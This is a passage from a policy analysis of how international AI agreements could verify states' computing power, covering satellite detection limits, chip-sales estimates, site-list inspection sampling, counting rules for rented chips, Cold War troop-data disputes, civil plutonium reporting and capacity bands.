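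Only four sites in the sample were below that line, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The physics suggests a limit of about this size. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on a building so small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

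Electricity records have the same problem. A data centre draws power unusually steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents draws only about 100 kilowatts, and millions of American businesses have comparable loads. A foreign inspector would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

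Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms. Epoch AI says sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute that its searches miss. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

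The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also expresses doubt that images alone can reveal even very large sites whose locations are unknown. Its two case studies show how much more analysts can learn from images once they have a site's address.

The first is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were not fully laid, and the steel appears to have neared completion only in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

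At the original Colossus site in Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Analysts had the site's address and the permitted number, so they could compare the turbines they counted with the number allowed.

Satellite images can't show the chips inside a building. Epoch AI's estimates of one site's power ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. Satellite images could therefore expose a site-list entry for a building that doesn't exist or is much too small for its declared computing power, but they wouldn't reveal that a hall with space for 75,000 H100-equivalents holds only 60,000.

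These limits all apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state that deliberately tried might conceal a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. State B's average site, at 75,000, is within that range. One hidden site of that size would add 5% to B's compute but only 0.6% to A's.

### What chip sales can reveal

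The other way to check a declared total is to add up the chips that a state has made, bought or smuggled, which doesn't require finding any buildings. If this estimate is accurate to within 10%, it could be off by 1.2 million H100-equivalents in either direction for State A, and by 150,000 for State B. State A's margin of error would equal 80% of State B's total.

B's analysts would have reason to worry about this, because the same percentage error gives the leading power much more room to hide compute. A would need 120 facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents each to hide 1.2 million. B would use up its own margin with only 15 such facilities, or with two sites of its average size. A would therefore also have more buildings to keep secret.

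Ten per cent is optimistic, because the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's sales data mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate, though some of those errors would cancel out in a national total. The best test for a lagging power is ChinaTalk's attempt to count every chip available to China.

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
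| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

If the errors were proportionally the same, an estimate of State B's 1.5 million would range from under 1 million to about 2.6 million. Among chips inside the country, smuggled ones are the hardest to count. ChinaTalk raised its central smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. For all smuggling through 2025, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's total.

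A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at about 2.8 million, working backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The agreement between two independent estimates is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

Without the chips abroad, ChinaTalk's categories add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 1.4 million if smuggled chips are left out too. Beijing's official figure for the end of 2025 converts to 1.6 million, halfway between the two. The uncertainty is too large to tell whether the official figure includes all, some or none of the smuggled chips, and it may not count quite the same kinds of chip as ChinaTalk does.

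Timing can create a discrepancy even when everyone is honest. Chips can take weeks or months to start operating after delivery, according to Epoch AI. China's official total grew to almost 2.5 times its size in the year to September 2026. At that rate, a two-month delay would leave the working stock about 14% below the delivered stock. A declaration has to specify whether it counts chips that have been delivered but are not yet operating, because otherwise an honest state could appear to be cheating.

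Sales data and satellite images are more useful together. The compute at known sites sets a minimum for the total. If analysts had located 46% of State A's compute, A could not credibly declare less than about 5.5 million H100-equivalents. Sales data give a rough estimate of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips worldwide unaccounted for, which would roughly limit the size of the largest hidden cluster.

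### What inspectors can do with a list

None of these methods requires a site list. What a list adds is a set of separate claims that inspectors can test one at a time. Say State B lists its 20 sites and two of the entries are false. Inspectors choose *n* sites at random and always recognise a false entry when they visit it. Their chance of catching at least one is

1 − [(20 − n)(19 − n)] / (20 × 19)

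With 5 inspections this comes to 45%, and with 10 to 76%. The same reasoning works for State A's 60 sites.

| Inspections | State B: 2 of 20 false | State A: 2 of 60 false | State A: 6 of 60 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 76% | 31% | 68% |
| 15 | 95% | 44% | 84% |

The chance of catching a false entry depends much more on the share of entries that are false than on the length of the list. Five visits are nearly as likely to find one when six of 60 entries are false as when two of 20 are. But a state with many sites is less likely to be caught if it falsifies only a few entries, and two sites of State A's average size hold 400,000 H100-equivalents.

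If State B left the same two entries false for three years and inspectors drew a new random sample of five sites each year, their chance of catching at least one false entry would rise from 45% to 83%. If inspectors recognised a false entry only 80% of the time, their chance of catching one in a single year's five visits would fall from 45% to 37%.

Inspectors needn't choose purely at random, either. State B's largest site holds more than a quarter of its compute, so they would probably always visit that one and draw the rest by lot. B must fix its list before it learns which sites they have chosen, or it could correct the entries just in time. (A sealed list would also meet this condition.)

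If a state declares only a national total, inspectors have no list of sites to sample from. They could visit a site found by satellite and count 80,000 H100-equivalents there, but that count would be compatible with a national total of 1 million, 1.5 million or 3 million. They could disprove the total only by counting more compute than the state had declared, which would require finding and visiting nearly all of its sites.

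The sampling calculation covers only correctness. Inspectors still need satellites, sales data and informants to check completeness, for example to find a twenty-first site that State B left off its list.

A list still helps show when a declaration is incomplete. Suppose an analyst spots an unfamiliar data centre in State B. If B declared only a total, it can reply that the total already includes the site, and nobody can show otherwise. If B submitted what was meant to be a full list, the missing entry is evidence of a violation and a strong reason for inspectors to request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

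### How much detail each rule needs

Whether these gaps matter depends on what the agreement is trying to prevent.

| Rule | Least detail that could work | Main gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of rapid growth | National totals at regular intervals | A sudden build-up between reports |
| Cap on national compute | A total if the state is far below the cap, a site list if it is close | Hidden sites |
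| Cap on cluster size | A list of the largest sites, with their network links | Hidden clusters above the cap |
| Limit on training runs | A site list and records of what the chips do | Undeclared runs and hidden sites |

Warning of rapid growth requires the least detail, because AI computing is growing so fast that moderate errors hardly matter. China's official total grew to 2.46 times its earlier level in one year. If the first total were 10% too high and the second 10% too low, the figures would still show twofold growth. If the errors went the other way, they would show threefold growth. If a state understated both totals by 10%, the errors would cancel out. A state could still mislead its rival by hiding a growing share of its chips, but it would have to hide half of them to disguise a doubling.

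Whether a national cap can be checked without a site list depends on how close the state is to the cap. Suppose State A is allowed 13 million H100-equivalents and a supply-based estimate puts its total at 12 million, plus or minus 10%. The true total could be as high as 13.2 million, so the estimate can't show that A has complied. If the cap were 15 million, the estimate would be enough and A wouldn't need to list its sites. Closer to the cap, a site list and inspections would help to show whether A had complied, unless the excess were at sites A had left off the list. Negotiators could ask for more detail only once a state passes, say, 80% of its limit.

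A national total doesn't help enforce a cap on cluster size, because State B's 1.5 million H100-equivalents could be at one site or spread across a hundred. If the cap is high enough, though, outsiders hardly need a declaration. Epoch AI counts only two known sites in the world above 1 million H100-equivalents, and a site that large draws several hundred megawatts or more. A cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be much harder to enforce, since satellites may not detect clusters of that size.

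The parties would also have to agree on what counts as one cluster. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not they are connected. A satellite image is unlikely to show whether two such buildings work as one machine, so the declaration would have to include network links. These are among the details a leading power most wants to protect.

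Checking a limit on training runs requires the most information, since the limit restricts what the chips do. State B's largest site, with 400,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month at the efficiency used earlier for 16 chips. A site list would show that B could carry out a run of that size but not whether it had.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models were produced as claimed and have the required properties. They must also account for all the work done at known data centres and check that there are no hidden ones. A site list mostly helps with the third task, by showing inspectors where to look. For the rest they would need other tools, such as security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic or power use, interviews with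 staff and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation, but that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

A hidden site matters more when the limit on training compute is lower, and proposed bans set that limit at 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. An undeclared facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably recognise, would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 12 days to reach 10²⁵ and 28 hours to reach 10²⁴.

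## Declaring only a national total

Even if two states declare their national totals honestly, the totals may not be comparable unless the states first agree on a unit, a date, the smallest facility that counts, and whose chips to include.

### Unit, date and minimum size

The H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, so it undercounts chips with other strengths. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic but very fast memory, and it is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which convert to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If negotiators counted each H20 as one H100, the stock inside China would rise from about 1.8 million to 3.1 million. Either convention could work, but the parties need a fixed conversion table that covers every chip model, or they will argue about conversion again each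 year.

The date of the total matters because the stock of computing power grows quickly. If a state's holdings grew at the recent pace of China's official total, the figure it reported for 1 July would be 57% higher than the figure for 1 January.

Definitions can also change between reports. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives an official Chinese figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 for the end of that year from the research firm IDC. The official year-end figure was 1,590. Chinese companies may have installed chips faster than IDC expected, or officials may have started to count more kinds of chip, but it's impossible to tell which from the totals alone. A treaty could require states to recalculate their old figures whenever the definition changes.

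A very low minimum size would cover consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues point out that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 of them would cross the 16-chip line in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten avoid the problem by leaving consumer cards out of their analysis. A high minimum would encourage states to split their chips among smaller facilities. If only facilities above 1,000 H100-equivalents counted, State B could put 900 in each of 150 buildings and leave 135,000, or 9% of its stock, out of its declared total without making a false statement.

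*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips through production and resale instead of tracking data centres, partly because small sites are hard to detect. That approach suits a national total. The minimum could then apply to all the chips a parent company owns, so a company would gain nothing by spreading them over more buildings.

### Territory, owner or user

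Tencent, a Chinese company, will get access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia through the British company Nscale, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. These chips would be part of Indonesia's total if states counted by territory, Britain's if they counted by owner (assuming Nscale owns the chips), and China's if they counted by user.

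American export law has just moved towards regulating the users of computing power. In 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore usually rent the same chip abroad. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions.

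The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau.

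"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk puts the B200, which is slightly older than the GB300, at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100. If the same ratio holds for the GB300, Tencent's chips in Indonesia come to 15,000 H100-equivalents, about 20 times the threshold.

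To address splitting across sites, the rule also adds together the compute that a customer uses in "linked data centres", meaning facilities that share work over a network as if they were one. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100-equivalents at each of ten unconnected sites.

For China, the largest of the three counts is more than twice the smallest. These estimates are all for roughly the end of 2025.

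| What the figure counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones (Epoch AI) | just over 1 million |
| Chips inside China, including smuggled ones (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million |
| Chips inside China plus those used remotely (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million |

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. A count by territory should also include smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

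The user count is the least certain. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is everything King thinks was available to rent, and she considers the lower figure much more likely.

Rented chips may matter more to China's AI than their number suggests. People in the data-centre business told Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* that many Chinese companies now train their models abroad and run them at home. ChinaTalk doubts that the foreign chips are much use for large training runs, because data takes time to travel to and from China. That objection seems weak, since the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with each other. If Caijing's sources are right, a total that counted only chips on Chinese territory would leave out much of the compute behind China's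 best models.

A total counted by user has a different weakness, because another state can change it. Data centres that already served Chinese customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If BIS refuses most of the applications, China's total by user could fall by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents even if no chips moved.

The choice affects the apparent gap between the two invented states. Suppose State A's companies own another 3 million H100-equivalents in third countries, and State B's companies rent 1 million of them.

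| Counting rule | State A | State B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 12 million | 1.5 million | 8 to 1 |
| Owner | 15 million | 1.5 million | 10 to 1 |
| User | 14 million | 2.5 million | 5.6 to 1 |

A laggard afraid of looking weak would prefer to count by user, though this would reveal how much it depends on its rival's companies. If A counted by owner and B by user, 1 million H100-equivalents would be counted twice. If both counted by territory, the 3 million abroad would be missing from both totals. That omission could be large in practice. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked at 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value.

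"User" also needs a definition. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and served around a billion people worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A workable count would have to include the company that rents the chips but not that company's customers, as the American rule does.

Territory is the easiest of the three to check, because inspectors can visit a building. They can trace ownership through sales records and company accounts. Who uses the chips changes whenever a contract ends, and mostly only the cloud companies have the records. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. Licence applications under the new rule should give Washington a better idea of that share, at least above the threshold. For now, the sensible choice is probably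 a territorial total with separate lines for chips that a state's companies own or rent abroad.

### What one number hides

A national total contains no addresses, so a missile planner can't use it to find targets. It also doesn't show how a state has divided its chips among sites. At the efficiency used earlier, State B could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days if all 1.5 million H100-equivalents were at one site. If the chips were split equally among 20 sites that State B could not link, the same run would take five months at any one site.

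A national total also hides the split between military and civilian use, provided that it covers both. It should cover both, because otherwise a state could reduce its declared stock by transferring chips to its defence ministry.

National totals still reveal the overall gap in computing power between states, and a second declaration shows how fast each state is growing. Declaring only a total therefore suits a state that mainly worries about sabotage, but not one that wants to hide its lead or its weakness.

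### The subtraction problem

A rival can also subtract the computing power at the sites it knows about from a declared total, as in the earlier example where only one of State B's sites was missing. Suppose instead that State B declares 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and outside analysts have found 15 of its 20 sites, which they think hold 1.3 million. They now know that about 200,000 are at sites they haven't found. Before the declaration, they might have assumed they had found nearly everything.

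How much the analysts learn from this depends on the errors in their site estimates. Suppose the estimates are as accurate as Epoch AI's power estimates (within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time), B's site of 400,000 is one of the 15, and the other 14 are equal in size. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the analysts can be about 80% confident that the missing compute is between 40,000 and 360,000. If they make the same mistake at every site, such as guessing the wrong chip model, the 15 sites could hold anything from 0.9 million to 1.8 million, and the analysts would learn nothing from the subtraction.

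China would currently get some protection from this kind of confusion. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres, but also reports that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Repeated totals reveal more than a single one. If B declares 1.8 million a year later and the analysts have seen only one new site, with 100,000, then B has installed the other 200,000 at sites they haven't found or in upgrades to known sites. Old errors about the 15 known sites hardly affect this conclusion, because they are the same in both years.

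The same arithmetic can expose the military share. If the accounts of B's companies add up to 1.4 million, its rival will suspect that the government holds most of the remaining 100,000.

Subtraction doesn't reveal where the missing chips are, or whether they are at one site or two hundred. It also doesn't prove that B has cheated, since B did declare them. It penalises honesty, because a false declaration of 1.3 million would have matched what the analysts already believed and given nobody a new reason to search. A state with secret sites is therefore tempted to leave them out of its total, and only an independent estimate, such as one from chip sales, is likely to reveal the omission.

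### The troop count in Vienna

Rival states have argued at great length over declared totals before. Talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna in October 1973 between 12 NATO members and the 7 members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. They discussed cuts to forces in Central Europe, defined as West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes the first seven years of the talks.

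NATO wanted both alliances to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. In November 1973, it presented estimates of 777,000 for itself, including 193,000 Americans, and 925,000 for the Warsaw Pact, including 460,000 Soviet troops. The Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared totals for the whole alliance of 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel as of 1 January that year.

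Western estimates had meanwhile been rising slowly. In October 1975, the British defence secretary told Parliament that the Pact had about 150,000 more ground troops than NATO's 780,000, or about 930,000 (Hansard, *NATO and Warsaw Pact force levels*). An August briefing by the CIA (1976) put the Pact at 950,000. In December, NATO revised its estimates, which then exceeded the Pact's declaration by more than 150,000 ground troops and by 17,700 air force personnel.

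The total determined who would have to make most of the cuts. The figures below are calculated from the reductions Brady gives, and both columns use NATO's own count of its troops.

| Ground troops | Using the Pact's figure | Using NATO's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact | 805,000 | over 960,000 |
| NATO | 791,000 | 791,000 |
| Pact's cut to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | over 260,000 |
| NATO's cut to reach 700,000 | 91,000 | 91,000 |

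The Pact was already at rough parity by its own figures, so it could ask for nearly equal cuts. If it really had 960,000 troops and cut only 105,000, it would keep 855,000 while NATO went down to 700,000. NATO refused to accept reductions until the two sides agreed on the data.

The gap between the two figures was about 16% of NATO's estimate, which is smaller than the likely error in most estimates of AI chip supply. So two states could easily have a similar dispute over compute even if both were honest.

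In March 1978, both sides presented more detailed breakdowns, which showed that the largest discrepancies were in the Soviet and Polish forces but not what had caused them. Brady suggests that the two sides may have been counting different people. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that normally belonged to the ground forces. Soldiers in army uniform with other duties would then appear only in NATO's count. The Pact can't have moved them all to its air force figure, because NATO's estimate for the air force was also higher than the Pact's.

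NATO next asked for figures by division and a long discussion of counting rules. The Pact replied that the West was using the dispute to learn how the Pact's forces were organised. NATO could not promise that division figures would settle the dispute. The two sides updated their data in June 1980, and the gap was still about 150,000. The talks ended in 1989 without an agreement.

### Was it really about the data?

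The numbers were probably partly an excuse. Brady writes that nobody who helped prepare the talks expected early or significant cuts. The Pact took part in exchange for a European security conference, and the Nixon administration used the talks to resist Senator Mike Mansfield's campaign to bring American troops home. The two sides also disagreed about whether to limit the West German army separately and whether advance notice of troop movements should also cover the western Soviet Union. Bluth, who studied Eastern archives, finds that the Pact was trying to preserve its military advantages while restricting West Germany's forces.

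Some of the political disputes narrowed over time, but the data dispute didn't. In June 1978, the Pact accepted the 700,000 ceiling in principle, on condition that NATO accept its figures. In November 1980, it apparently dropped its demand for separate national ceilings, again based on the figures it had already presented. In December 1979, NATO proposed a modest first cut of 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops. This proposal also depended on agreed data, and the unexplained 150,000 was five times the proposed Soviet cut.

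The most convincing explanation is that the lack of inspections made the starting figures so important. If inspectors could have counted the troops that remained after the cuts, a false figure at the start would have done less harm. In 1973 the Pact argued that negotiated inspections were an excuse for Western spying, and by 1980 it had only begun to discuss some kind of "special procedures". Western governments could not rely on their own intelligence instead. The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* introduces a paper on the agency's limited ability to detect a Pact violation and, "more important", to prove one. Because political objections kept inspectors out, NATO had good reason to refuse a ceiling based on a number it didn't believe.

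A compute agreement could run into the same difficulty if it required percentage cuts from a declared total. A state that understated its total by 16% would start with an advantage that nobody could later measure. A cap that inspectors can check afterwards would depend much less on the first declaration. The parties could also break a disputed total down by chip model before asking for sites. That might show whether a discrepancy came from smuggled imports or from the conversion of domestic chips, without revealing any addresses.

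### Publishing what the rival already knows

By the late 1980s, Soviet leaders had changed their minds about secrecy. The Warsaw Pact's defence ministers met in Warsaw in July 1988 to discuss publishing their military data. The minutes are in the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*.

Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, told the others, "We can no longer hide anything." He said the figures had to be accurate because NATO already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. If the Pact understated its forces, Western intelligence would notice and accuse it of lying, and if it overstated them, on-site inspections would expose the deception.

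The figures were meant to be accurate but not detailed. General Anatoly Gribkov, chief of staff of the Warsaw Pact's joint forces, reminded the meeting that they would publish only totals, with no breakdown by country or theatre of war. The Polish minister, Florian Siwicki, wanted propaganda ready to stop NATO from using the figures to justify a new round of the arms race.

NATO published its comparison first, in November 1988, and challenged the Pact to disclose the real size of its forces, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. The Pact answered at the end of January 1989 with a full page in *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The Los Angeles Times article *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* compares the two counts.

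| | Pact forces, Pact's count | Pact forces, NATO's count | NATO forces, Pact's count | NATO forces, NATO's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 3,573,100 | 3,090,000 | 3,660,230 | 2,213,593 |
| Tanks | 59,470 | 51,500 | 30,690 | 16,424 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers | 71,560 | 43,400 | 57,060 | 14,458 |
| Helicopters | 2,785 | 3,700 | 5,270 | 2,419 |

The published figures were close to what Yazov had told his colleagues in private. He had said the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks than NATO and an artillery advantage of about 1.2 to 1. The *Pravda* figures give a lead of 28,780 tanks and an artillery ratio of 1.25 to 1. This doesn't prove that the published figures were true, but the Pact apparently hadn't invented a separate set for the public.

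Yazov may have overestimated how much NATO knew. The Pact declared almost 8,000 more tanks than NATO had estimated, eight times the margin he had mentioned. At least part of the difference arose because the Pact included light tanks, while NATO counted only main battle tanks.

The larger disagreement was now about NATO's forces. The Pact credited NATO with nearly twice as many tanks as NATO claimed, and almost four times as much artillery. The Pact counted guns from 75 millimetres upwards, while NATO started at 100, and NATO had many more guns than the Pact in that range. The Pact also included naval personnel, of whom NATO had about twice as many. It could therefore describe the balance as "rough parity" by adding categories in which NATO was strong, without lying about its own forces.

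Western governments objected to the Warsaw Pact's comparison of forces but welcomed the disclosure. In the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*, a State Department official complained that the Pact had inflated NATO's strength by counting American forces with missions outside Europe. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, rejected the claim of parity but said NATO could now enter negotiations with a better understanding of each side's perspective. The British Foreign Office also welcomed the disclosure and asked the Pact to explain how it defined its terms.

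In late 1989, Air & Space Forces Magazine still described the conflicting counts as a major obstacle that negotiators had to deal with before discussing cuts. That January, a European diplomat in Moscow had told the Los Angeles Times that NATO now cared more about limits on each category of weapon, and ways to verify them, than about an agreed starting point. The diplomat's view proved more accurate, since the two alliances signed a treaty on conventional forces in 1990. The political thaw in Europe obviously helped, but the episode supports the view that a disputed total is much less of an obstacle once both sides accept limits that inspectors can check.

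### Yearly totals for civil plutonium

Nine states have routinely declared national totals for plutonium, which can fuel reactors or bombs. Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States each agreed to report their civil holdings once a year, under guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1998 as INFCIRC/549.

The reports divide separated plutonium, which is ready for use, into a few categories, such as plutonium in storage at reprocessing plants, in fuel factories and in fresh fuel at reactors. States also estimate how much plutonium their spent fuel contains. They don't have to name individual sites, and the guidelines don't cover military stocks.

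The guidelines also separate ownership from location. A state reports the plutonium on its own territory, along with how much of that is foreign-owned and how much of its own plutonium is abroad. This matters a great deal for Japan, which owned about 45 tonnes at the end of 2022 but had only about 9 tonnes at home, with the rest in Britain and France. A compute declaration could copy this format and add a line for rented chips.

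The guidelines do not provide for inspections to check the reports. In Japan, Germany and other states without nuclear weapons, the agency's inspectors monitor the same plutonium under separate agreements. The nuclear powers have no general duty to allow this monitoring.

Even Japan's totals were not always complete. In 2014, outside observers noticed that the country had left 640 kilograms of plutonium out of its reports for two years running. It was in unused fuel that a power company had loaded into a reactor during a shutdown, and Japanese officials said that fuel inside a reactor didn't have to be counted. The missing plutonium was enough for 80 weapons by the agency's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms per bomb. The omission seems to have come from a counting rule rather than an attempt to deceive.

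China's record shows how easily a state can stop reporting under a voluntary system. It reported 40.9 kilograms of separated civil plutonium for the end of 2016, then stopped filing reports. It was building fast reactors and reprocessing plants at the time, so foreign governments had more reason than before to want the figure. China may have stopped in order to hide a growing stock with a military purpose, or for a more ordinary reason, but the guidelines gave the other eight states no way to find out.

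China publishes its total computing power, which is good publicity while the figure is rising fast. Beijing could stop publishing it if it became embarrassing or militarily sensitive. A treaty would therefore need a fixed reporting date and an agreed response to a missing report, such as a right to demand a meeting or an inspection.

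## Declaring capacity bands

A state that refuses to publish an exact total may still agree to publish a range. If State B declared 1 to 4 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.5 million, its rival could no longer subtract the capacity it had already found to learn how much was missing.

States could also declare a range for each site. State B would give a data centre's name and address and say that it holds, for example, 30,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents. A single national band hides the size of the gap between two states, but it leaves inspectors with no addresses to visit. With site bands, inspectors would know every address and lack only the exact capacity of each building.

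### One band for the whole country

Suppose the parties agree on bands that each span a factor of four, starting with 1 to 4 million H100-equivalents and then 4 to 16 million. State A, with 12 million, declares the second band, and State B, with 1.5 million, declares the first. A reader who knows only the bands learns that A has between 1 and 16 times as much compute as B. The true ratio is 8 to 1, but the declarations would be the same if A had just above 4 million and B just below it.

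The two governments would learn more than this, because each knows its own total. A could work out that its lead is between 3 to 1 and 12 to 1, and B could work out that A's lead is between 2.7 to 1 and 10.7 to 1. The bands therefore hide more from third countries and the public than from the two governments.

Narrower bands hide less about a state's capacity but give earlier warning of growth. The last column below assumes that B's stock grows by a factor of 2.46 each year, as China's official total recently did.

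| Width of bands | State A declares | State B declares | Possible ratio | Growth before B changes band | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 to 16 million | 1 to 2 million | 4 to 16 | 1.3 times | 4 months |
| Fourfold | 4 to 16 million | 1 to 4 million | 1 to 16 | 2.7 times | 13 months |
| Tenfold | 10 to 100 million | 1 to 10 million | 1 to 100 | 6.7 times | 25 months |

With fourfold bands, State B could more than double its stock, from 1.5 million to 3.9 million, and truthfully repeat the same declaration, so bands this wide are poorly suited to an agreement meant to warn of rapid growth.

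How much a band hides also depends on what the rival already knows. If A's analysts could count B's chips about as well as ChinaTalk counted China's, they would estimate that B had between just under 1 million and 2.6 million. A declaration of 1 to 4 million would rule out only the bottom of that range, so A would learn almost nothing from it, although A would have an official statement to hold B to later.

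Wide bands do prevent some disputes. In the Vienna troop talks, the Warsaw Pact's figure of 805,000 and NATO's estimate of more than 960,000 would both have fallen within a band of 500,000 to 2 million. But the negotiators needed to know how many soldiers each side should send home, and they couldn't have worked that out from a band.

### What site bands add up to

Site bands hide the national total much less well than a national band of the same width. Suppose State B's largest site, with 400,000 H100-equivalents, falls in a band of 120,000 to 480,000, and its other 19 sites each fall in the band of 30,000 to 120,000. The lower limits add up to 690,000 and the upper limits to 2.76 million, so the possible national totals still span a factor of four, as each band does.

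It's very unlikely, though, that all 20 sites are at the bottom of their bands, or all at the top. If each site is as likely to be in the lower half of its band (30,000 to 60,000) as in the upper half (60,000 to 120,000), and similarly for finer divisions, most of the errors cancel out. An analyst could then be about 80% confident that B's total is between 1.3 and 1.7 million. The estimate would go wrong if B had filled most of its sites to a similar level, but satellite images would help correct for that.

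So a state that is behind and wants to hide it shouldn't choose site bands. They are better for protecting commercial details, such as how densely a company fills its data halls.

Inspectors could check a site's band by visiting and counting until they were sure the number fell inside it. They would have much more trouble noticing growth. State B could add 1.26 million H100-equivalents, an increase of 84%, and all 20 entries would still be true.

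The lowest band could sensibly start at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the satellite detection limit that Koopmanschap and Barten give. Below that size, the parties would mostly have to rely on each other's declarations.

### Ranges for chemical plants

The closest working model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its members may not make chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients have ordinary uses, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules with different rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects members' declarations and sends inspectors.

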